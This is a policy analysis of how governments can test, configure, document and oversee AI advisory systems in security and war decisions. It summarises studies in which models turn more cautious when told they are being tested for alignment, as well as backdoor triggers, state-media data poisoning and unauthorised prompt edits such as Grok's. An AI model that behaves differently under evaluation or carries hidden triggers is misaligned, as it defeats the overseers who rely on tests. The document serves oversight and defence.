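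Testers can make a test hard to recognise by mixing its questions into ordinary work, and they can compare the system's behaviour before and after it enters service. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also suggest requiring systems to produce readable records that accurately show how they reached an answer. These measures help most against a model that reacts to obvious signs of a test. They cannot rule out a trigger that only an enemy knows, so even when a system passes, a government should keep specialists who would notice that an answer makes no sense.

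Rare events are a more basic difficulty, because a ministry will never have 200 confrontations between nuclear powers to test a system on. Simulated crises can show whether a system becomes erratic under a deadline or recommends force too readily, but not whether its advice is right, because nobody knows how a real opponent would have responded.

Much of the work in a crisis is still ordinary, such as translating intercepts, describing sources and noticing that two reports disagree. A system does these tasks every day in conditions where people can grade it. A government could validate the system on those tasks and record on the model card that nobody has validated its advice on whether to escalate. This reply concedes most of the objection, because officials would still have no tested AI advice on the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, though they would know the advice was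 untested.

### Does testing take too long?

The Pentagon's argument for speed applies to all this testing, and analysts make a similar one. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI can breach a British analytic standard that requires comprehensive coverage of the available information. A ministry that spends a year testing a system has also made a mistake if the system would have found a warning in ten thousand foreign newspaper articles that no one had time to read.

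An institution should match the test to the stakes. A translation tool whose users can see the original text might need a few weeks of testing. A system that forecasts foreign reactions could start at once in shadow mode, in which it answers the same questions as the analysts but nobody acts on its answers. The ministry collects evidence while the system runs, and if the answers are good, the ministry loses only the benefit of using them during those first months.

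Untested tools may save less time than their supporters expect. Hughes and colleagues ran an exercise in which senior British officials received AI-derived intelligence. The officials questioned it much more closely than they would other sources, and they were unwilling to take high-stakes action on it alone. Several wanted a formal scheme for approving models. If officials elsewhere react the same way, they will get answers quickly from an untested system but then spend time arguing about whether to believe them.

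Developers' frequent updates are harder to accommodate, since a new version can replace the old one before a long test ends. An agency can keep its bank of cases and rerun overnight the parts that software can score, while specialists regrade a sample. It has to keep the cases secret from the supplier, since a developer who sees them may train the next version to pass. It also has to know when the system has changed.

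## What evidence of its configuration should a government demand?

An agency can tell that its AI system has changed only if it knows exactly what it tested. The name of the language model is not enough, because the instructions, documents and settings used with it can change its advice considerably. A government should demand a dated record of everything that affects the advice, evidence that the running system matches the record, and a new test after any important change.

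### One approved model, sixty systems

Two foreign ministries that buy the same model may get quite different advice about the same naval exercise if they configure it differently. One might connect it to newspapers and tell it to keep answers under 100 words, while the other connects it to diplomatic cables and tells it to list every objection.

A system's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves in use. It includes the model version, which needs to be identified exactly because developers often sell several versions under similar names. It also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each question and that users rarely see. For example, a system prompt that asks for brief answers can cause the model to leave out a dissenting view.

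The system may also fetch documents for the model to use, a step called retrieval. If nobody has added a cable since March, the model may describe a government that fell in April as still in power. Tools let the model take actions such as searching the web or querying a shipping database. Without the database, it may guess where a vessel last docked. Permissions determine which files and tools the model can use. If they are too narrow, it misses evidence. If they are too broad, its summaries may reveal secrets to someone who could not open the original files, as an opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns.

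Sampling settings, mainly temperature, control how random the answers are. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely next fragment of text, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely fragments more often. Filters are separate checks that block or alter questions and answers. A filter that blocks discussion of nuclear materials could delete the sentence explaining why a cargo is harmless. Logging rarely affects the advice, but without logs nobody can later establish which settings produced it.

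A ministry with three model versions, four system prompts and five document collections has 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 possible systems. Testing one leaves 59 untested, and adding a choice of two temperature settings would double the total to 120.

### What a sentence can do

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military victims, and economic cost. He then repeated every question with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Willingness fell in every model, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

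The sentence also changed which factor most influenced the models' answers. Without the sentence, it was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian victims mattered most for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The evidence that they gave more weight to civilian victims was mixed. The scenarios were very simple, and Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But an agency that mentions the test in its prompt and later removes the mention may approve a much more cautious system than the one its officials use.

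Users can also make a model more cautious on purpose. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had a small model from the company Mistral play eight nations through a 14-day crisis. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one model and ten runs per setting, and they did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A government that relies on such an instruction also needs to know if someone removes it from the prompt.

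Wording had smaller effects in the nuclear benchmark. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the scenarios saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. DeepSeek then recommended nuclear threats or use 8.3 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models' recommendations did not change significantly. In the game about Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, a prompt emphasising coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent.

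A setting can influence a model's decisions without making them reckless. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models usually took more risks when a question described potential losses, but in three English-language geopolitical scenarios they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions.

Instructions about which language to write in can have a much larger effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* describes a fictional contest in which a model advised a nuclear power that was already winning against an opponent unable to retaliate. Given a prompt in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of 30 runs. It launched in 93 per cent when the prompt also told it to write its analysis in English, and in 37 per cent when that instruction specified Japanese and the rest of the prompt stayed in English. An agency might well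 add such an instruction to make the system's reasoning easier to audit, without expecting it to affect the advice.

The effect also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in all four languages. Differences like this complicate any attempt to save time when testing the 60 systems. If one full test takes 100 hours of specialists' time, testing all 60 takes 6,000. The ministry could instead test one baseline and then change one part at a time, which needs only ten tests: the baseline, two other model versions, three other prompts and four other collections. But with GPT-5.2 as the baseline, the ministry could conclude that a prompt in Japanese makes little difference, when it makes a large one for Claude Sonnet. It is safer to approve one or two combinations, test them fully and block the rest.

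Language can also affect more routine work. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) found that models' judgments of a situation's urgency varied substantially with the language of the prompt and the text. It also found that even a linguistically adequate translation could distort the urgency.

### Grok's changed instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that President Trump later questioned about Venezuela, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. A user who asked about business software might get a reply about attacks on white farmers.

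In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. The company did not name the person or publish the wording. On this account the model itself stayed the same, so a customer who checked only its name and version would not have noticed the change.

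xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. It had blamed an earlier incident, in February, on an unapproved prompt change too, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

Publishing the prompts did not solve the problem. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok produced antisemitic posts in July and that xAI removed a directive from its prompt. xAI's review quoted a line from the system prompt and blamed it for the posts. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that this line is missing from the prompt history xAI had published. Because xAI was updating the public copy by hand, he recommends that it update automatically whenever a new prompt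 goes live.

Asking a chatbot for its instructions is less reliable than having a record of them. One user obtained what looked like the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok 4, but Willison notes that the model may have found the ordinary version's prompt through a search. A government that runs a model on its own computers avoids some of these problems because the supplier's employees cannot edit the prompt overnight, though the government's own staff and contractors still can.

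### What the system reads

Outsiders can influence a system's advice without access to its settings by changing what the model learns from or retrieves. A state that publishes enough text may do this unintentionally.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared a large open training dataset with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent for some search terms. They then trained a small open model further on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Further training on other Chinese text had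 a weaker effect in the same direction.

Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. An analyst who asks in Chinese to get closer to the sources may therefore receive answers that better match the government's view. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, but warn that states could exploit it. Their audits mostly used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media substantially more often. This is evidence of what the models have memorised, but only indirect evidence of how they answer political questions.

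Whether Russia has deliberately manipulated chatbots is more disputed. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get them into AI training data than to reach human readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

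*LLMs grooming or data voids?* challenges that figure. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots several times and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. Their study was small, and they present it as preliminary.

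The lower figure should not reassure a foreign ministry much. Its specialists often ask narrow questions about places that reliable sources barely cover, and the chatbots cited Pravda under those conditions. TildeOpen's developers remove the network's sites from their training data, and a ministry could block them from retrieval too. But a list of banned sites misses the same material when it appears elsewhere. In the Chinese dataset, just 12 per cent of the documents that matched state media came from a known government or news site. A ministry also needs to know where each document in its collection came from and who added it.

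### Which evidence proves what?

Few people have proposed requiring a government to see proof of a system's configuration before using it for security work. The article in The Cipher Brief comes close, proposing that agencies trace where their data came from, who checked it, who can alter it and whether the system logs those alterations, as part of proving that a system is fit for its purpose. Jensen and colleagues want independent evaluation of any model in use, together with its particular prompts, documents and tools. Neither proposal ranks the evidence a supplier might offer.

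The table does so, from weakest to strongest, according to how much each kind reveals about the advice officials will actually receive.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's assurance | The supplier made a promise | That the promise is true |
| Model card | What the developer discloses about the model's abilities and faults | Anything about the ministry's own prompt, documents or settings |
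| Exported settings record | Which settings the system had stored on a given date | That nobody changed them later, or that the export is complete |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | The files are identical to the approved ones | That the files are any good, or that the system is using them |
| Independent inspection | An outsider compared the record with the running system | That it stayed the same afterwards, or that its advice is sound |
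| Repeat test on the deployed system | How the whole system answers the test questions now | Why its answers changed, or how it will answer other questions |

A cryptographic fingerprint is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. If inspectors approved a system prompt with a fingerprint beginning 7f3a, and the prompt now on the server has one beginning c210, somebody has edited it, though inspectors cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the edit was an improvement.

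Fingerprints work best for files the government holds. When a model runs on the supplier's computers, the government usually sees only a name and a version number. For each answer in his study, Chupilkin stored what a customer can record: the time, a fingerprint of the prompt, the model he requested, the model the service said it used, and the company running it. These records identify the prompt exactly but not the model, which Chupilkin notes companies can change without notice. A government with more bargaining power than a researcher could also demand the fingerprint of the model file and send inspectors to check that the supplier is using that file.

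A repeat test comes last in the table because it is the only evidence that measures the advice itself. It can expose a change that no document records. A model's answers vary between runs, so testers have to compare how often each answer appears before and after deployment. If the frequencies have changed, the settings record and the fingerprints help testers find the cause.

A model card and a settings record may be enough for a tool that translates newspaper articles. If a system's output could lead to the boarding of a foreign ship, a government should demand all of the last four kinds of evidence.

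### A record for a cargo tool

The example below is for an invented tool that helps naval intelligence analysts work out what a ship is carrying. The last column lists the changes that would require a new test.

| Part | Approved setting | Retest if |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Suggests what goods on a manifest are; a weapons specialist checks each suggestion | Anyone wants it for another purpose, such as recommending a boarding |
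| Model version | Version 4.2, on the navy's own servers | The version changes at all |
| System prompt | Text 7, fingerprint 7f3a…; requires two possible explanations for each item | Any word changes |
| Retrieval | Customs codes, export-control lists and 12,000 past manifests | Staff add a new type of source, or replace over 5 per cent of the documents |
| Tools | Ship-tracking database; no web search | Staff add, remove or replace a tool |
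| Permissions | Reads only files the analyst may open; cannot format or send reports | Access becomes wider or narrower |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2; three runs, with disagreements shown | Either setting changes |
| Filters | Block weapon-building instructions but allow names of materials | The rules change |
| Logging | Stores the question, documents, answers and settings for ten years | Logging fails; staff also stop using the tool until it works |
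| Last full test | March, by evaluators from another agency | A year passes, or the tool makes a serious error |

A new model version would always need a full new test. After an edit to the system prompt, rerunning the stored cases overnight may be enough, unless the answers have shifted.

In the case of the false report on the Chinese ship, a record like this would have shown whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The ban on formatting reports would also have kept this tool from making an unchecked answer look like finished intelligence. But the analyst could still have pasted the answer into a different chatbot, so an agency also has to control which other systems its staff can use.

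### The people who fit the system together

Most of the settings in such a record are chosen by the people who fit the AI system into an existing organisation, not by the model's developer or the analyst who uses it. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls these people integrators. They may be officials or contractors such as Palantir.

Integrators have to understand developers, who may know nothing about how a government decides to use force, as well as ministers and generals, who seldom know how a model works. When a system fails, people tend to blame a design fault or a user's mistake, and they may never ask who wrote the system prompt or connected an outdated database.

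Müller and colleagues give an example from the Second World War. Japanese forces reused codewords for locations, and American codebreakers suspected that "AF" meant the island of Midway. The Americans broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed that Midway was the target of a planned attack. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration, because better-trained users would have changed their codewords. Similarly, a good model can give bad advice if nobody has explained to analysts which questions its documents can answer.

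Integrators may also be too weak to insist on safe settings. A minister who is tired of reading two explanations for every cargo can ask a contractor to delete the instruction that requires them from the prompt, and the contractor may fear losing the work. Müller and colleagues recommend compulsory training for integrators, regular discussions with users, minimum standards for the job and thorough documentation. A government could also require the integrator to sign the configuration record and a second person outside the minister's office to approve any change.

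### Secrets, updates and paperwork

Suppliers may object that their settings are trade secrets. In July 2025 neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind disclosed the system prompts of its most advanced systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). A rival could copy a carefully written prompt, and an attacker could look for ways around it. But a government can inspect a prompt under a confidentiality agreement, and much of the configuration of a system built for a ministry belongs to the ministry. Suppliers will probably be least willing to disclose training data. If they refuse to disclose an item, the record should list it as unknown, so that whoever approves the system knows that nobody has checked it.

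Agencies also have secrets to protect, since a system prompt or a list of sources can reveal which country they are watching. Inspectors with security clearance can read the full record. The agency could also give a parliamentary committee the fingerprint of a classified prompt, which does not reveal the text. If the committee later investigates a mistake, its cleared staff can check whether the prompt they receive is the one the agency registered at the time.

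Frequent updates are a harder problem, because an agency that freezes its configuration may miss a security repair or keep using a model worse than its replacement. The agency could keep using the old version until the new one passes its test, and install urgent repairs under a temporary approval that excludes the riskiest uses. The supplier would have to keep the old version available in the meantime. A configuration record would also help agencies apply the rule in Trump's June memorandum against unapproved "material" changes, because it lists in advance the changes that matter.

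The most serious objection is that a perfect record can describe a system that gives terrible advice. A record for the targeting system used before the Minab strike could have listed the target database correctly without revealing that the entry for the school was years out of date. Officials might also treat a complete record as a sign that the system is safe. Only tests and specialists can find bad advice, and an agency that can afford only records or testing should choose testing.

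However, records make mistakes much easier to trace. Suppose the cargo tool wrongly identifies pump parts as centrifuge components. With the original settings and documents, investigators can repeat the question many times, then change one setting or document at a time. If the error becomes rare when they restore last month's system prompt, they should look first at who changed the prompt and why.

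## How can human experts be kept in the decision, and at what cost?

Advisers can lose their part in a decision even when the AI system passes its tests and matches its configuration record. A good test result may speed this up. Once a ministry has shown that its chatbot translates cables as well as its linguists do, the finance office will ask why it still pays the linguists, and the minister will have a better excuse for taking her questions straight to the chatbot. Keeping specialists involved therefore requires rules about people and procedure, such as whom officials must consult and how long a review must last.

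The CIA has produced an intelligence report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, stressed that people will still make the important decisions, as The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports. But someone who relies on such a report to make a decision has no analyst to question about it.

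### The CRAFT principles

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, July 2026) sets out five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The three researchers, from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, drew on experts' contributions to a university webinar and on policy and technical literature. They disclose that a language model helped them gather and combine sources, criticised parts of the draft, wrote the first version of a table and helped with the final edit. They do not report testing the principles in a government ministry.

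The first safeguard is for policymakers to decide whether to use a model at all, for which tasks, on what information and on whose computers, and to review those choices regularly. They should not simply accept a supplier's default settings, and they must keep the capacity to do the work without the model.

Fourie and colleagues are concerned that staff who leave research and drafting to a model may lose those skills, and that the institution may come to depend, sometimes without knowing it, on tools whose supplier can change the terms without notice. A ministry could check its capacity by asking whether its own people could still deliver a sound brief on a border dispute by Friday if the supplier cut off the service on Monday. The principles do not specify how many staff this takes or how often they should practise.

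Rigour means treating all model output as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources and tested it with human expertise, calling in specialists where necessary. Accountability means a specific person answers for each decision the model contributed to. Fourie and colleagues think this is possible only where control and rigour are already in place, because people can't answer for work they neither directed nor checked.

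Fairness requires policymakers to ask at every stage who or what the model under-represents, and to consult sources outside it. The training data of many commercial models comes mostly from a few languages and countries. A foreign ministry's chatbot might draw most of its information about a small neighbour from a larger rival's newspapers.

Transparency means that officials state where and how they used a model, giving more detail the more it supplied substance rather than just corrected grammar. Fourie and colleagues argue for disclosure because people must be able to understand how a policy came about to accept it as legitimate. They don't consider hiding the use of a model plagiarism, because there is no other author to steal from.

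These principles deal well with unchecked relay, and the demand to keep capacity directly addresses replacement. They are weaker against bypass, because a minister who consults only a chatbot could name herself as the accountable person, disclose what she did, and decide that no specialist was necessary.

### Recommendations for decisions on war

*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, August 2025) collects 19 policy briefs on the use of AI in deciding whether to go to war. The Australian Department of Defence funded the research, and the researchers discussed their first recommendations with senior Australian officials. The briefs have different authors, who do not always agree.

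The sociologist Jenny Davis makes the recommendation closest to this subject. She wants "experts-in-the-loop", meaning that people who know the field in question, such as senior officers and intelligence specialists, take part in the decision itself. She contrasts them with technicians, who can tell whether the software is running properly but not whether a rival's troop movements look like last year's exercise. Davis would prohibit automated decisions to use force, give experts basic technical training, and keep training and assessing them in their own fields. One difficulty is that the most senior expert is not always the best informed. The person who knows the rival's exercises may be a desk officer too junior to be in the room.

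In her own brief, Erskine fears that a decision-support system will seem able to take responsibility for decisions in leaders' place, and will make complicated judgments about war look as if they have a single certain answer. She wants governments to teach leaders that the outputs are statistical guesses, state that leaders remain responsible, and build reminders of the system's limits into its design. In a joint brief, she and Davis expect new systems to route information around existing chains of command. They want governments to plan for this and restore the reviews that are bypassed.

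Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, wants governments to leave some slack in the process, because a procedure with no spare time fails when something unexpected happens. He suggests using virtual reality exercises to speed up a simulated crisis until the participants can no longer reason about what they are doing or override the system. A ministry could then set deadlines that give people more time than they had at that point.

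In other briefs, Yee-Kuang Heng proposes a permanent "challenge function" in Australia's defence assessments, with staff who routinely question AI output long before a crisis. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body of technical, legal and ethical experts to advise those deciding on the use of force. Ashley Deeks advises against replacing people with machines that are no more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human mistake more readily than a machine's.

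Osonde Osoba is less worried about deskilling. He sees it as a consequence of specialisation, which may make teams of people and machines better at their work. This is plausible for skills that nobody will need again, but people will still need to be able to spot the machine's errors. He also describes a hypothetical case in which slow checks on AI weaken deterrence, because an adversary knows that the defending state will take longer to respond.

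### Eight measures and what they cost

The table lists eight measures that a government could adopt, the route of displacement that each mainly addresses, and its chief cost.

| Measure | Route | Chief cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's judgment written before the AI answer | Unchecked relay | Extra time on every question |
| Named expert's sign-off | Unchecked relay; also bypass, if it covers leaders' own questions | Blame may fall on someone with little power |
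| Visible label on AI-assisted reports | Unchecked relay | Readers may ignore it or distrust sound work |
| Protected dissent channel | Bypass | Senior officials' time; risk of leaks |
| Second analysis by a separate team | Unchecked relay | More specialists |
| Minimum review time | Unchecked relay | Delay |
| Regular work without AI | Replacement, through lost skills | Lower output |
| Junior posts that train future experts | Replacement | Salaries for work a machine could do |

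Of the measures for keeping experts in the decision, having them make their own judgment before they see the AI's has the most experimental support. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants' guilt with the help of a fictitious AI system. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases. The AI's assessment fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half the participants saw the assessment before giving their own judgment, and half saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

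The participants were members of the public. Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In one-off decisions, having people commit to a judgment first reduced automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people assessing whether psychiatric patients would become violent. That task is closer to a minister's problem than most laboratory tests are, because both involve predicting what somebody will do next.

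Experts can also easily abandon a written judgment once they see the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which people's first answer differed from the AI's. The least confident switched to the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time, and the most confident 35.9 per cent. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers looked for this pattern after the experiment. If the pattern holds in government, writing down a judgment first would protect a new analyst less than a specialist with ten years' experience of the country. The ministry should at least keep the first version, so that a supervisor can see whether an analyst changed her mind and ask why.

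If a ministry produces 1,000 AI-assisted reports a year and analysts spend 20 minutes writing a first judgment for each, the requirement takes about 333 hours, or eight weeks of one person's time. Analysts' irritation may be harder to manage than the added hours. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. Irritated analysts may write a token sentence and move on, so it makes sense to limit the requirement to questions where a mistake would matter.

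When a named expert must sign off on a decision, everyone knows whom to ask about it, and earlier research suggests that people rely on machines less when they must answer to others. But a signature alone can mean little. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, which officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see the system's assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

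Much of that agreement may be sound, since it includes prisoners the system rated low risk. Still, an official can press "confirm" without forming a view of her own. A better form would have her list what she checked, which sources she opened, and one reason the AI could be wrong. In the research on forcing measures, asking people for such a reason reduced over-reliance more than an ordinary explanation from the system did. She also needs the power to refuse, which the acting chairman of the humanities endowment did not have over the letters that carried his name.

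A sign-off rule that applies to leaders can also limit their ability to bypass experts. For example, an order to board a foreign ship because of its cargo could require a weapons specialist's signature, even if the commander had already used a chatbot to identify the cargo.

The best argument for labelling AI use in reports is the false report about the Chinese ship, which looked like an analyst's finished work. "AI-assisted" would have been too vague to help much, and readers will stop noticing those words once most reports carry them. A useful label would have read, "A chatbot identified this cargo. No weapons specialist has checked the identification." Anyone planning the operation would then have known to ask a weapons specialist to check it.

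Labels also need common rules. Intelligence experts cited by Hindustan Times said that parts of the US government use different tools under different standards, with no single standard for verifying their output. A "checked" label could therefore mean a full review in one agency and a quick read in another. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI-derived findings, but this work is at an early stage.

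A protected dissent channel lets an adviser send an objection past her superiors without risking her career. She can use it when she learns of a plan on which nobody consulted her, or when the others in a meeting have accepted an AI system's advice that she disputes. But a recorded objection may change nothing, as the Energy Department's dissent on Iraq's aluminium tubes showed.

Objections also get lost as a report moves upwards. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document usually leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and her doubts about her sources. It proposes replacing that document with a searchable log of the analysis. A log would preserve a dissent that a summary dropped, though a president is unlikely to search one. A safer rule would require any summary of a report with a formal dissent to include the dissent on its first page.

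A second team can do its own analysis, as in Heng's challenge function. It has to work from the original documents and without the first team's AI system. If a second analysis takes four hours, doing it for all 1,000 reports takes 4,000 hours, which is more than two full-time analysts can do in a year. Doing it only for the 50 most consequential reports takes 200 hours. An AI system can argue against the draft instead, which takes less staff time. It should preferably be a different model from the one that helped write the draft.

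The nearest evidence on compulsory review time comes from software design. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reviews work suggesting that small obstacles, such as an extra click or a disclaimer, slow people down at important moments and can reduce their reliance on AI. A compulsory wait is a larger obstacle of the same type, but it cannot ensure that people use the time to read.

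The Cipher Brief notes that an analyst may get correlations from a machine in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, validate the sources and approve the product. Some of that wait is wasted, and governments will be tempted to cut all of it. But review can be fast with enough reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Ten minutes is too short for a difficult target, but it might have been enough to recognise a school with a football pitch visible in the satellite picture.

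A government can help protect its supply of experts by having analysts work without AI some of the time, perhaps one day in ten. If AI doubles a team's output, this lowers output by only 5 per cent, because in ten days the team produces as much as it would in 19 unaided days, instead of 20. The CIA plans to put AI assistants into all its analysis platforms within about two years, so its analysts will soon get unaided days only if the agency schedules them.

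It is unclear how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors who got worse at finding bowel growths were still doing some examinations without AI, so an occasional unaided day may not be enough. A ministry would have to score the unaided work and increase the practice if the scores fell.

Junior posts are probably the hardest to defend in a budget. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) cites research indicating that AI brings the largest efficiency gains to people with less skill and experience. A manager could conclude that one senior analyst with a chatbot can do the work of a senior and three juniors. That may be true for several years, but when the senior analyst retires, nobody will have trained to replace her. The case for keeping junior posts is based on how people learn a trade, and no trial has yet compared ministries that kept them with ministries that did not.

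### Is a mandatory human check worth having?

Kahn warns that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security, and argues that a mandatory check may add to the load on someone already under stress. She would put the effort into training and testing instead. She still wants people held responsible, and in her view they can be responsible for a machine without controlling it directly. An F/A-18 pilot, for example, keeps his hands off the stick during a catapult launch but still has to monitor the launch and answer for the aircraft. Militaries already decide who is responsible when a ship runs aground, and she expects them to write similar rules for autonomous systems.

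In one of the Australian briefs, Paul Lushenko describes a survey of officers at two American war colleges. It found that human oversight was among the features that affected how much the officers trusted a military AI system. This adds to her argument, because if the promise of a human check makes everyone else trust a system more, a check that does not work is worse than none.

Supporters of the check argue that responsibility depends on it. A machine cannot answer for a war, so a person must, and she can do so honestly only if she had the duty to form a judgment and the chance to say no. If no approval is required, a leader can say that the system identified the threat and events followed. Davis and Erskine both worry that officials will gradually come to assume the judging has happened elsewhere, without ever deciding to stop judging themselves. The check can also catch errors. Officials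 stopped the operation against the Chinese ship because they looked again at the intelligence, and even a check that catches one such error in several years may be worth keeping.

The same evidence can support either side, since staff also reviewed the entry for the school in Minab several times and left it unchanged. Which approach is better depends partly on the task. The navy can learn from repeated catapult launches when people should not intervene, but no government can learn through repeated trials when its leaders should stay out of a decision to go to war. This favours requiring a judgment for rare, serious decisions and using Kahn's approach for frequent, measurable ones.

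Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, would divide the work between people and AI differently. He once received an assignment to merge several streams of operational and intelligence reports into a new decision-support tool. A deputy had signed the order days before leaving and named no contact, and it went to several wrong offices before reaching Canter weeks overdue. He thinks software could have sent it to the right office at once, and could also start predictable tasks and compile progress reports. But he would leave ownership of the task and the first framing of the problem to people, then bring in AI, partly to challenge the plan. He thinks heavy automation in this case would have made a bad idea look official.

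Siddiqui, the American diplomat, similarly assigns templates and cable formats to machines, and judgment and negotiation to diplomats. Their best argument is that experts' time is scarce. If automating routine paperwork frees ten hours of a desk officer's week, she can write 30 first judgments of 20 minutes each without working longer hours.

The plan's weak point is that somebody must decide which questions are routine, and Iraq's tubes could have looked like a routine question of identifying metal. Canter suggests that an automated tool might one day leave certain offices out when a late decision would do more harm than an incomplete one, which would build bypass into the software. He recognises the political danger and the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike, and he would confine such choices to systems that follow explicit rules written by people. Even so, the office left out may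 be the only one that knows the rocket's dimensions. A ministry that adopts his plan should let any specialist office reclaim a question that the software has marked as routine.

### When a leader will not listen

All eight measures depend on someone with power wanting the advice. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as the work of observing the world and making sense of it, which decision-makers delegate because they cannot do it all themselves. A leader who believes a chatbot now lets her do that work herself can take it back.

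In two cases from Siddiqui's career, experts did their job and produced the analysis, and neither case involved trusting a machine too much. In 2013, her team's warning from Baghdad ran against Washington's assumptions. In early 2021, she worked in a State Department unit that used AI to track disinformation aimed at Afghanistan. The unit measured an 800 per cent surge in coordinated messages that Iranian, Russian and Chinese actors were amplifying, and proposed a response, which institutional resistance blocked.

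A law can require a leader to receive a named specialist's advice in time to consider it before acting, and can require a record of the advice and its receipt. It can also make some decisions invalid without that step, though this is much harder to arrange for war and diplomacy. No procedure can make her read the advice with an open mind or follow it. In a democracy she is entitled to reject it, since she, unlike the specialist, was elected.
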